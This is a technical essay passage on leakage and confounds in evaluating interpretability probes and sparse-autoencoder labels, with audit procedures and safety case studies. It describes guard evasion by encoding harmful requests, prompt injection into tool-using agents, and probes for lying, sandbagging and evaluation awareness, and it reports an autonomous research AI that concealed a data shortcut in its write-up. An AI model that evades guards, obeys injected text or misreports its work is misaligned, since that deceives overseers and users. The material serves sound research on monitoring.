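*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses one of the cleaner procedures. It studies models in which a few huge activations cause a single direction to account for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained after removing that direction, using label scores as one measure.

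The labels were written from one set of Wikipedia articles and tested on another. Each set had about 500,000 tokens, and neither was in the SAE's training sample. Latents were ranked by importance on a third set, so the choice of which ones to label did not depend on the test articles either.

For each latent, the label-writing model received up to ten of the strongest excerpts and five from each quarter of the activation range. The test used up to 50 firing excerpts across the four quarters and 50 random non-firing ones. Delisle and Tan computed the boundaries between quarters using only the articles set aside for writing labels. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each wrote labels and judged the other's.

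They also used *harder negatives*, non-firing excerpts in which a latent with a similar decoder direction does fire. Random negatives are usually about something else, so even a vague label can exclude them. The average AUROC for randomly chosen latents in the ordinary SAEs, with Qwen writing the labels and Mistral judging, ranged across models from 0.72 to 0.83 with random negatives and from 0.64 to 0.71 with harder negatives.

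Swapping the writer and the judge sometimes mattered even more. The 100 most important latents in the ordinary GPT-2 SAE scored 0.470 when Qwen wrote the labels and 0.665 when Mistral did. Removing the dominant direction raised the score by 0.257 with Qwen's labels and by 0.049 with Mistral's. With Mistral's labels and harder negatives, removing it did not improve the score, which went from 0.629 to 0.619. Testing only one writer-judge pairing and one kind of negative could therefore give a very different estimate of the benefit.

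Delisle and Tan did not run a version with shared articles, so their results don't show how much the separation lowered the scores. They also report no label-free baseline, which would be useful because excerpt length could reveal the answer for a latent that fires mainly near the start of a paragraph. Each excerpt has up to 32 tokens before the target token, and excerpts near the start of a paragraph are shorter.

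### A scoring plan for one latent

Suppose the harmfulness team wants to label one latent and claim that the label describes when the latent fires in new documents. The team splits its documents into three sets, keeping near-copies in the same set, and takes at most one excerpt from each document.

| Documents | Firing excerpts | Non-firing excerpts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit set | 30: the 10 strongest and 5 from each quarter of the range | None | Write three labels and set the quarter boundaries |
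| Selection set | 40: 10 from each quarter | 40 random | Choose one label |
| Evaluation set | 100: 25 from each quarter | 100 random and 100 harder | Report the score |

This takes 170 documents in which the latent fires. If the latent fires once in a million tokens, the team needs at least 170 million tokens.

The team first runs the model on longer passages, including the token that marks the start of a text. Chen found that omitting this token made the latents' activations almost unrecognizable. The team then cuts 64-token excerpts, placing the strongest activation at a random position in each. Non-firing excerpts have the same length and come from the same mix of document positions. For fuzzing, the team copies the marks from a firing excerpt onto each non-firing one.

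A different model from the writer judges the excerpts in random order. The team then runs three controls on the same items:

1. It replaces the label with those of 20 other latents. The average balanced accuracy should be close to 0.5.
2. It scores rules that use only the excerpt's length, its place in the file, or the number and position of any marks. The best of these is the label-free baseline.
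3. It swaps the writer and the judge and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of label.

Suppose the label is "requests for instructions on making weapons", and the judge recognises 24, 22, 16 and 10 of the 25 excerpts in each quarter, from strongest to weakest. It also wrongly accepts two of the random negatives and 30 of the harder ones. The balanced accuracy is 0.85 with random negatives and 0.71 with harder ones, with standard errors of about 0.02 and 0.03. A test using only the strongest quarter and random negatives would have given 0.97. The team should report results for each quarter, because the label fits strong activations well but misses most of the weakest ones.

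Drawing new evaluation excerpts five times would show how stable these numbers are. The team can also rescore the 20 excerpts in the fit set that came from the four quarters and compare the share recognised there with the share recognised in the evaluation set. For one latent, that difference has a standard error of about 0.11, which is too large to be useful. Averaging over 100 randomly chosen latents reduces it to about 0.01, which is small enough to detect an inflation of a few hundredths from reusing excerpts.

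## Auditing a finished pipeline

An auditor with a paper and its code wants to know whether evaluation data influenced any fitted component, and how much of the score depends on that influence. The auditor can detect the influence by reading the code, but measuring its effect on the score usually requires rerunning the pipeline. The steps below start with the one that takes the least work.

| Step | What it misses |
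|---|---|
| 1. List every fitted component, with the data and class labels it used | Choices that the researchers made before releasing the code |
| 2. Search for near-copies across the split | Copies in very different wording |
| 3. Refit everything strictly on the same folds | Folds that separate near-copies |
| 4. Restore one leak at a time | Effects that depend on the order |
| 5. Rerun the whole pipeline on shuffled class labels | Estimation leakage |
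| 6. Swap the fitted basis or dictionary for a random one | Inflation that affects only the fitted one |
| 7. Put an interval on the gap | Variation in anything that stayed fixed |
| 8. Score the frozen pipeline once on untouched data | Cues that old and new data share |

### Listing what each component used

For every scaler, basis, dictionary, probe, threshold and feature label, the auditor records which rows were used to produce it and whether their class labels were used too. Sharma suggests asking what information from the held-out set can reach the fitted part, and how directly, because checking only whether preprocessing came before the split is too coarse. The auditor also lists settings, such as "layer = 17", and needs logs or earlier versions of the code to find out how each value was chosen.

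The auditor can also test the list by replacing the evaluation prompts' activations and class labels with random values, then refitting with the same seeds. If the pipeline is strict, every mean, direction, weight and threshold will stay exactly the same. The test covers only components that the code refits, so it won't show how someone chose a hard-coded layer.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, ran a related test on two AI systems that carry out research on their own. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a properly evaluated classifier should not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. One system reported 71% accuracy when the ceiling was 70%. Its code showed that it had used only part of the dataset, but its paper did not mention this.

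### Finding leaks in code automatically

Some leaks can be detected without running the code. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that follows each dataset from loading to scoring. It distinguishes operations that treat each row separately from those that combine rows, such as computing a mean or fitting PCA. If a combined quantity includes test rows and then affects the training data, the tool gives a warning. It also checks for overlap between training and test data, and for repeated scoring on the same test data when there is no independent test set.

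In a sample of 100 notebooks that the researchers also checked by hand, the tool found 40 of 59 leaks and gave one false warning. It gave a warning for 29.6% of about 108,000 public notebooks.

Six of the misses came from libraries the tool didn't support, and three from models that the code saved to disk and loaded again. Interpretability projects often save activations in one script, train an SAE in another and fit the probe in a third, so the tool would probably miss more leaks in these projects. By design, it also doesn't check for splits that separate related rows, because detecting those requires knowing what the rows mean.

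*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds this analysis and automatic fixes to a code editor. When the code has used a test set repeatedly, the fix inserts a placeholder for loading a new test set, which someone still has to collect. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) describes software that refuses to run calls that would cause leakage.

Language models can check the paper as well as the code. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) gave six models a published study that reported 99% accuracy at recognising gestures, using data from only six people. All the models concluded that the same people were probably in both the training and the test data. But the prompt asked specifically about leakage, and the test used only one paper, which was flawed, so it didn't measure how often the models would raise false alarms. Luo and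 colleagues tested a language-model auditor on several kinds of flaw in AI-generated research. Its accuracy was 51% with only the paper and 74% with the logs and code as well.

### Refitting on the same folds

The auditor first reproduces the published score, then reruns the pipeline with every fit and choice made using only the training portion of each fold. The folds, seeds and number of training examples should stay the same, or the gap between the two scores will partly reflect chance differences between splits. If near-copies fall in different folds, the auditor then repeats the second run with grouped folds, which keep near-copies together.

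*Scoring Without the Engine* (2026), an audit of models that rank sources for AI search engines, shows why the folds need a separate rerun. The original folds split the data by engine-query pair, so the same query could appear in both training and test data. When the folds were split by query alone, a simple linear model's score fell only from 0.401 to 0.379, but the score of a model that was not given the query fell from 0.485 to 0.065.

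The correction also reversed the conclusion that the more compute-intensive features were unnecessary. A version that used only simple text patterns scored within 0.04 of the full model with the original folds, but the difference was 0.16 with the corrected folds. Baselines with no fitted parts scored the same both times, as they should. An auditor of a probe could use prompt length as such a baseline, since a change in its score would reveal an unintended difference between the runs.

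A gap of zero might mean that there is no leakage or that the audit can't detect it. The auditor can tell which by planting a leak, for example by adding a tenth of the evaluation prompts to the fit set. *CleanScore* (2026) did this for audits that compare a model's accuracy on benchmark questions and on rewritten versions. One model was deliberately trained on the test questions, which raised its accuracy by 49 points, but the audit missed the leak. The model answered all 100 leaked questions correctly, and it also answered 98 of the rewritten versions correctly because they kept the same answer options.

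### Attributing the gap

A strict pipeline often differs from the original in ways unrelated to leakage. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), a paper on an R package for leakage audits, separates these differences in a case study on ovarian cancer. The task was to predict three-year survival from the activity of 2,000 genes, using 2,015 samples from 14 studies. Each row of the table shows the pipeline from the row above with one change.

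| Pipeline | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out one study at a time; pick 100 genes within each training set | 0.610 | |
| Use all 2,000 genes | 0.682 | +0.072 |
| Split the samples at random into five folds | 0.717 | +0.035 |
| Add three leaked features | 0.810 | +0.093 |

Korkmaz attributes only the last 0.093 of the 0.200 gain between the top and bottom rows to explicit leakage, so comparing those two rows alone would overstate its effect. That 0.093 came from three features Korkmaz had planted, one of which was the patient's outcome with random noise added. Dropping the original gene selection added 0.072 because the classifier's own penalty selected better from 2,000 genes than the fixed rule did. This gain was not leakage, since the original selection used only training data.

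The 0.035 is harder to classify. A random split puts samples from the same study on both sides, which Korkmaz calls optimistic bias but not leakage in itself. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's definition, this counts as leakage if the claim is about patients in new studies, but not if the claim is about new patients in these 14 studies.

Korkmaz also points out that the shares depend on the order of the changes. Leaks overlap, so one that adds a lot to a clean pipeline may add little when another leak has already pushed the score close to 1. An auditor should therefore measure each leak twice, by adding it to the clean pipeline and by removing it from the original one. With four leaks, 16 runs are enough to test every combination and average each leak's effect over all orders.

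### Shuffling the labels before everything else

In a permutation test, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the class labels and reruns the pipeline. If b of B shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). The average shuffled score is more useful than the p-value for finding leakage. It should be close to an AUROC of 0.5, and a much higher average means the pipeline can produce a good score without any signal.

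A label-shuffle test works only if every step that used labels runs again after the shuffle. Yang and colleagues give an example with 200 rows of random numbers and 10,000 features. Their code picks the 25 features that best match the labels, then splits the data and trains a classifier, which is 76% accurate. If an auditor keeps those 25 features, shuffles the labels and retrains only the classifier, accuracy will fall to about 50% because the features were picked to match the old labels, and the pipeline will look clean. If the auditor shuffles first and then picks the features again, accuracy will stay far above 50% and reveal the leak. Likewise, SAE latents selected with labels must be selected again after the shuffle, and a contrast basis must be refitted.

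A quicker version keeps the predictions fixed and compares them with shuffled labels. It shows only that the predictions are related to the labels, which is also true when the labels have leaked. Korkmaz used it on all four pipelines in the cancer study, and each had a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles.

The test also has to include the choice of layer, so a paper that reports its best layer should compare it with the best layer under shuffled labels. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on shuffled labels to predict whether a model's medical answers were correct. The average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer averaged 0.557 across 16 combinations of model and writing style, and reached 0.622 in one. With real labels, the AUROCs were between 0.71 and 0.77, still well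 above those of the best shuffled layers.

*Excess Separability* (2026) recomputes the maximum over layers for every shuffle of the labels. To speed up the test, it uses the fact that a least-squares probe's held-out predictions equal a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so the matrix needs to be computed only once per layer and fold. A thousand shuffles over 24 layers then take seconds on a laptop. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, or for any pipeline that used labels to choose its basis or latents, because the matrix would then change with every shuffle.

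Without a shortcut, the auditor has to repeat all the fits. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did so for a logistic probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 prompts. It reran the entire procedure, including the inner cross-validation that sets the penalty, 200 times for each layer. Testing each layer separately doesn't account for picking the best one afterwards.

If all wordings of a scenario have the same class label, the auditor should shuffle labels between scenarios so that the wordings of each scenario still share a label. Shuffling individual prompts would give near-copies conflicting labels and hide the overlap leakage. For contrast pairs, the auditor should randomly swap the two labels within each pair.

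### An interval for the gap

To put an interval on the gap, the auditor draws independent units, such as scenarios, with replacement and calculates both AUROCs on each draw. The interval is the middle 95% of the differences over a few thousand draws. The draws should use saved held-out predictions, because resampling scenarios before splitting them could put copies of one scenario in both the fit and evaluation sets. The interval is usually somewhat too narrow because the fitted components stay the same in every draw.

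Resampling cross-validation repeats instead of patients makes a confidence interval far too narrow, because it leaves out the variation between patients. In a separate comparison on matched folds, Korkmaz estimated a gap of 0.180, with an interval of 0.172 to 0.186 from resampling 20 repeats of cross-validation on the same patients. Intervals based on the spread between folds have a similar problem. Roth found that the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 55% of the time.

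### Checks on a hallucination detector

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) ran several of these checks on language models in *The Detectability Gap*. They studied whether a model's wrong answers are harder to detect when it keeps repeating the same one than when they vary. Some of their detectors were logistic regressions on features from diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. The features included the model's confidence when it settled on each word.

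- They scaled the features separately within each training fold.
- They shuffled the class labels, and detection fell to chance.
- They replaced the features with random numbers, and the AUROC stayed within 0.06 of 0.5.
- They searched for duplicates and found no problem.
- They corrupted the stored correct answers, and no feature changed.
- They overwrote all later steps with noise, and the features from earlier steps did not change.

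The last two checks are especially convincing because they are exact. If a feature had used the correct answer or a later step, its value would probably have changed. The other checks are less conclusive. A test with shuffled labels would not detect leakage from features or penalties that the researchers had chosen earlier using the true labels, and a test with random features can't reveal a leak in the real ones.

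None of these checks covers the most important weakness Darshan and colleagues found in their own study. They sorted questions into "repeated" and "varied" by how well three sampled answers agreed, and their simplest detector also measured agreement. Its AUROC was 0.35 to 0.46 higher for the varied answers, largely because of how they defined the groups. When they kept the groups but measured differences in wording over the whole response instead, the gap fell to between 0.13 and 0.29.

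Even then, the same answers determined both the group and the score. For one model, the researchers therefore sampled 18 answers to each of 50 questions per dataset and used nine to assign the groups and the other nine for scoring. The gap in wording was 0.31 and 0.14 on two datasets but 0.07 on the third, where a measure based on meaning gave a gap of 0.02.

### Confirming once on untouched data

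The most reliable untouched data are prompts written after the pipeline is frozen. They stop being untouched once the team changes something in response to a score on them.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents ways to use a holdout set repeatedly. With its Thresholdout algorithm, researchers never see the holdout data directly. They submit a measurement, and the algorithm compares its average on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, the algorithm only confirms that they agree; otherwise, it returns the holdout average with random noise added. The confirmations reveal very little about the holdout, so the number of measurements can grow exponentially with the holdout's size, provided that the number of disagreements grows no faster than the square of that size.

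Their other method, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout. There are at most 2^k possible sequences of k answers, so researchers can end up with at most 2^k different classifiers. If each has a probability β of a misleading score, the probability that at least one score is misleading is at most 2^k × β.

With 2,000 independent prompts, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a fixed classifier's measured accuracy is off by more than 0.05 to about 0.00009. If the classifier was instead chosen using nine yes-or-no answers about its performance on those prompts, the limit rises to about 0.05. With 100 prompts, the limit for an error above 0.1 is 0.27, even for a fixed classifier. These are worst-case bounds and the real risk is usually lower, but most interpretability datasets are too small for the guarantee to help, so it is simpler to score the data once.

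### When the result depends on the analysis

A result can be free of leakage and still change if another competent researcher makes different choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this for circuits, which are small sets of connections inside a model that supposedly produce a particular behaviour. Mahale looked for the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete a sentence with the right person's name, and varied seven choices, including the search method, the way of disabling connections and the score, using only options from published code.

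Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour comes from and how many components are involved. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) pointed to early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) pointed to late layers.

When everyone used the same score, the statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs. With circuit size held fixed, the figure was 27% for the discovered circuits and 42% for random ones, so the discovered circuits contained some information. Changing the random seed, which determined the prompts, made almost no difference, so testing on new prompts of the same kind probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. The study covers one small model and one task.

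These differences are leakage only if a researcher picks the combination with the best evaluation score. An auditor should rerun the strict pipeline with a few reasonable alternatives and report the range of results.

### An invented audit

This audit and its numbers are invented. A paper claims that ten directions in a model's activations reveal whether a prompt is meant to manipulate the model, even in new scenarios. It reports an AUROC of 0.93 on 300 prompts, five wordings each of 30 manipulative and 30 ordinary scenarios. The auditor begins by listing the fitted components.

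| Component | Data used | Class labels used? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaler | All 300 prompts | No |
| 100 PCA directions | All 300 prompts | No |
| The ten directions with the largest class gap | All 300 prompts | Yes |
| Layer, best of 24 | Cross-validated scores on all 300 prompts | Yes |
| Probe weights | Training folds | Yes |

The folds are random, so nearly every evaluation prompt has another wording of the same scenario in the training data. The auditor reruns both the original fitting and the strict fitting, once with random folds and once with folds that keep all wordings of a scenario together.

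| | Random folds | Folds grouped by scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Original fitting | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Strict fitting | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The total gap is 0.19. The random folds account for 0.12 of it if the auditor starts from the strict pipeline and 0.08 starting from the original one, or 0.10 on average. The fitting leaks account for the other 0.09. The auditor then adds each fitting leak separately to the strict pipeline, keeping the grouped folds. The leaked scaler and PCA leave the score at 0.74. Choosing directions with all the labels raises it from 0.74 to 0.82, and choosing the layer by its evaluation score raises it from 0.74 to 0.78.

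Next, the auditor shuffles the labels between scenarios 500 times and reruns both pipelines in full each time. The original pipeline averages 0.84 on the shuffled labels. The strict pipeline averages 0.50 and reaches 0.74 in three runs, which gives a p-value of 4/501, or 0.008. If the auditor had kept the chosen directions and layer and shuffled the labels of individual prompts, the original pipeline would also have averaged about 0.50.

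With ten random directions instead of the fitted ones, the strict score is 0.69. The difference of 0.05 has an interval of −0.04 to 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance.

Resampling the 60 scenarios gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.31 for the gap of 0.19. Resampling the 300 prompts as if they were independent would have given 0.14 to 0.24. Finally, the auditor writes 40 new scenarios and scores the frozen strict pipeline on them once. The AUROC is 0.72, with an interval of 0.56 to 0.86.

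Leakage accounts for 0.19 of the 0.43 by which the published score exceeds chance. The activations contain some information about manipulation in new scenarios, but the audit found no good evidence that the ten fitted directions are better than random ones. If the paper had claimed only to recognise new wordings of the same 60 scenarios, the random folds would have been appropriate. The clean score would then be 0.86 and the inflation 0.07.

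### What a paper should report

Baygin and colleagues ask authors to state the independent unit, the data behind each preprocessing step, the selection procedure, the number of examples per class, the treatment of missing data and the way they combined scores across folds. For an interpretability pipeline, others can repeat the audit if the paper also provides:

- the claim, including what will be new when it applies
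- a file that gives each prompt's group and its set or fold
- the data and class labels behind every fitted component, including the training text of any SAE and the excerpts behind any feature label
- every layer, rank, latent count, penalty, threshold and seed that the team tried, with the scores used to choose among them
- the model version, prompt format and token position, or the saved activations
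- the held-out prediction for every example, so that others can calculate intervals
- the average score of the whole pipeline on shuffled labels, and which steps ran again after each shuffle
- how many times the team scored the final evaluation set, and what it changed afterwards

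## What happened when safety results were refitted or retested

A safety score can fall in a stricter test because the test removed leakage, removed a confound or used a new kind of data. Only the fall from removing leakage counts as inflation. A confound is a property of the dataset that correlates with the class label, as when all the harmful prompts are commands and all the benign ones are questions. It is usually present in both the fit set and the evaluation set, so keeping the evaluation data out of the fit does not lower the score.

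### Removing leakage

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether a model's activations reveal that an earlier step in its working is wrong. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, made corrupted versions by replacing the result of one step, and used a linear probe to tell clean contexts from corrupted ones. With ordinary cross-validation folds, versions of the same problem could fall on both sides of the split. Keeping all versions of a problem in one fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 on any of the five models, and the AUROC rose on four of them. For Llama-3.2-3B, two runs with ordinary folds at the same layer gave 0.985 and 0.995, a larger difference than grouping made on any model.

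The near-copies here have opposite labels, which can lower a score, but the signal was apparently too strong for that to matter. All 500 problems come from 12 templates, so grouping by problem doesn't hold out the wording, and the result covers only new problems of familiar kinds. Despite their high scores, the same probes could not predict whether an error would reach the final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53.

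Leakage had a much larger effect in *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which studied Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Attackers can get past such a guard by encoding a harmful request, for example by putting invisible characters between the letters. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the guard had failed to read the request, or had represented its harmful content and approved the request anyway. They trained a linear probe on the guard's activations for 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts in plain text, then applied it to the same prompts in 19 encodings.

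The probe was tested on new encodings of the same 200 prompts it was trained on. It could have memorised which prompts were harmful and recognised them in encoded form, which is overlap leakage. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained on half of the prompts and scored encoded versions of the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. For the encoding that swaps letters for look-alike characters, the AUROC for Llama Guard fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

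Training on half as many prompts could also lower the score. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues compared the half-size probe's scores on encoded versions of its training prompts with its scores on held-out ones. It scored between 0.147 and 0.238 higher on the training prompts in seven combinations of guard and encoding, including this one. The half-size probe must therefore have scored about 0.99 on its training prompts, no worse than the full-size probe, so memorization can account for the whole drop.

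On encodings that the guard's base model cannot decode, the difference was only −0.011 to 0.048. A probe can recognise a familiar prompt only if the activations still carry its content, so these encodings are a poor control for this leak, which is largest when that content is present.

The main finding held, but the effect was smaller. With invisible characters, the share of harmful prompts that the probe classified as harmful and the guard still approved fell from 17% to 8% for Llama Guard and from 23% to 7% for WildGuard. Zhang and colleagues treat the new figures as lower bounds, because a probe that can't rely on memorization also misses some real content.

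Duplicates can also have little effect on the score. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. A probe separated the activations of the "honest" and "dishonest" versions with an AUROC of 1.000 for four models and 0.9997 for the fifth. Keeping all answers to a question in the same fold lowered the AUROC by at most 0.019.

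As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe told these apart almost perfectly too, which suggested a leak. Averaging activations over short or formulaic answers had made some vectors bit-for-bit identical, and ordinary folds could put copies on both sides of the split. When Zolfaghari kept duplicates in the same fold, the control probe's AUROC was still between 0.99 and 1.00 from the first layer on, so the duplicates had added at most about 0.01.

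The remaining signal comes from fine-tuning itself, which leaves a recognisable mark on activations whatever the training data. The control contained no information about honesty but a lot about which model was running. The honesty probe has the same problem because it also compares two separately fine-tuned models. With only one independently trained model per class, no split of the answers can solve it. A better test would fine-tune several honest and several dishonest models and hold out whole models. However, Zolfaghari found that the honesty and fine-tuning directions were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that the fine-tuning mark is not the whole signal.

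### Removing a confound

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied agents that use tools such as email and calendars. An attacker can hide instructions in the text that the agent reads, and a probe is supposed to detect when this has just happened. In the usual evaluation, the negative examples are other moments from the attacked conversations. But the injections arrive at predictable points and make the text longer. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, and no activations, reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on new tasks in familiar applications.

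Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with a clean twin, the same moment of the same task without the injection. Across six models, the median AUROC of standard probes was 0.99 in the usual test and 0.87 against the twins. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 80% of the twins and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Leakage probably doesn't explain these results, because almost all the test attacks came from user tasks that were absent from training.

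When Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data, the probes flagged 17% of the test twins and 11% of the test look-alikes, and the AUROC against twins rose to 0.98. Part of that gain came from a different classifier, which had already reached 0.92 on the original data. All three probes scored near 1 on the usual test, so it could not show which was best. The 0.98 may still be slightly too high, because the benchmark reuses one attacker account in each application. In applications absent from the training data, which shared no accounts with it, the AUROC was 0.92.

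In lie detection, the confound is often the system prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. If each answer follows the prompt that produced it, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the persona's prompt, so they also placed both answers after that prompt.

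In a further test, the correct answer breaks an instruction that the wrong answer follows. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)" or "[11]". The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for eight published probes, a chat version of one of them, and a new probe.

| What the probe was trained on | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Instruction test |
|---|---|---|---|
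| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (logistic regression) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful (PCA) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Role-played honesty and deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
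| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe: statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The published probe that changed least was trained on true and false replies to identical prompts, so the prompt could not have revealed the label. The shared prompt removes the confound, but it also makes the true answer less likely than the false one and contrary to the instruction to play the persona. This may be why some probes rank false answers above true ones. The fall from 0.901 to 0.328 is therefore probably larger than it would be in a test where likelihood and obedience were unrelated to truth.

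The new probe's perfect score on the instruction test is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues trained it on examples in which the model had to disobey an instruction to answer correctly. Its score of 0.976 on the personas is better evidence. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the instruction test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 under the shared prompt.

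Format is a confound in research on evaluation awareness, which asks whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers usually train probes for this on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that classified 98.8% of benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the chat requests. When a language model rewrote chat requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation. Some rewrites had accidentally included answers. Removing the answers raised the rate for multiple-choice rewrites from 55–70% to 94–95%, so their presence had partly hidden the effect of format.

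Devbunova then trained a probe on both formats for both classes, which reduced the 94.5% to 7.2%. That improvement may be overstated. A rewritten request has the same label as its original, and the paper describes an ordinary 80/20 split, so an original could be in the training set while its rewrite was in the test set. The new probe also classified every conversational evaluation prompt correctly, but those prompts all came from a single dialogue dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset.

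Wang and colleagues suspected that phrasing explained why their harmfulness probes failed on new datasets. They replaced the harmful part of each request and kept its structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with Alpaca as the benign data, was 99.3% accurate on the original HarmBench test and 21.0% accurate on the cleaned requests, which it should have classified as benign. After a language model paraphrased the cleaned requests, accuracy rose to 98.0%.

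Leakage may have exaggerated that fall. The HarmBench figures for cleaned requests are multiples of 0.5 percentage points, which is consistent with testing on all 200 requests rather than only the 40 held out. Most cleaned requests therefore probably had a near-copy in the training data with the opposite label. As with Yen's contrast pairs, this would lower accuracy, and paraphrasing would undo much of the effect. Wang and colleagues also tested on XSTest's safe prompts, which avoid this problem because they are not edited copies of the training prompts. The false-alarm rate was still 40% to 80%.

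Prompt length can be a confound. In Zhang and colleagues' data, harmful and benign prompts differed in length, and the difference persisted in every encoding. Using a permutation test with freely shuffled labels, they found readable content in 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. These counts fell to 6 and 7 when they shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length.

### Moving to new kinds of data

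In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help a probe for harmful intent generalize to unfamiliar prompts. They expected a probe that uses only a few latents to pick up fewer accidental patterns than a dense probe, which uses the whole activation. The training set had 4,046 prompts, based on harmful requests from HarmBench and benign ones from Alpaca. Some were jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to defeat safety training. Others contained an innocent task, such as counting the words in a harmful request. The unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

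The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out prompts of a familiar kind and 0.999 on new kinds. Probes using about 20 SAE latents were also nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap to the dense probe.

Another comparison suggests that the SAE discards information that matters for new prompts. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of each activation. This probe scored 0.002 lower than the dense probe on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones. Fine-tuning the SAE reduced the gap on new prompts by only about a fifth, to 0.039.

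Smith and colleagues also added the probe's training prompts to the text used to fine-tune the SAE, varying how many times the prompts were repeated. This made no significant difference to scores on the new data. The experiment comes close to measuring dictionary-training overlap, but it does not show how much that leak would inflate a score, because they did not add the evaluation prompts.

The SAEs did help find a confound. Only the benign dataset contained questions, so a latent that activated on question marks was among those that best separated the classes. Smith and colleagues standardised the formatting before running the final tests, which probably helped the dense probe too.

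Smith and colleagues' 0.999 is hard to compare with the near-zero accuracy of some of Wang and colleagues' probes on HarmBench, partly because Smith and colleagues had cleaner and more varied training data. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, and HarmBench contains only harmful requests. A general drop in a probe's scores could therefore bring its accuracy close to zero even if it still ranked harmful requests above benign ones.

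Later tests with more datasets were less favourable to dense probes. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares five-fold cross-validation with holding out one whole dataset at a time, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, put the gap between the two methods at 0.08 to 0.16 in pooled AUROC, and report that dataset-specific shortcuts among SAE latents did not causally explain it. Eleven of the datasets contain only one class, so the AUROC has to be computed from pooled scores of probes trained on different data, and shifts in scores between those probes may account for some of the gap.

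David and Fomin held out whole datasets from a set of 13. They found that adding a short instruction to classify the input raised the average AUROC by up to about 0.04. Instructions that used the meaningless labels A and B helped about as much as instructions that named the classes "malicious" and "benign".

A probe can also look good because of the benchmark chosen to test it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes on four benchmarks. One probe had an AUROC of 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median over all four was 0.485. The best median was 0.661, which is slightly inflated because it is the highest of ten.

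Suitable test data are hard to obtain for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) explains that a probe needs examples on which the model is certainly not sandbagging, but that these examples should also resemble the evaluation under suspicion. If the model is sandbagging on the examples labelled benign, its scores elsewhere will look low by comparison, and the probe may miss the problem. The table below has no pair for sandbagging, and it has none for refusal because Nakamura scored the refusal-subspace ablation only on held-out prompts.

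### The paired results

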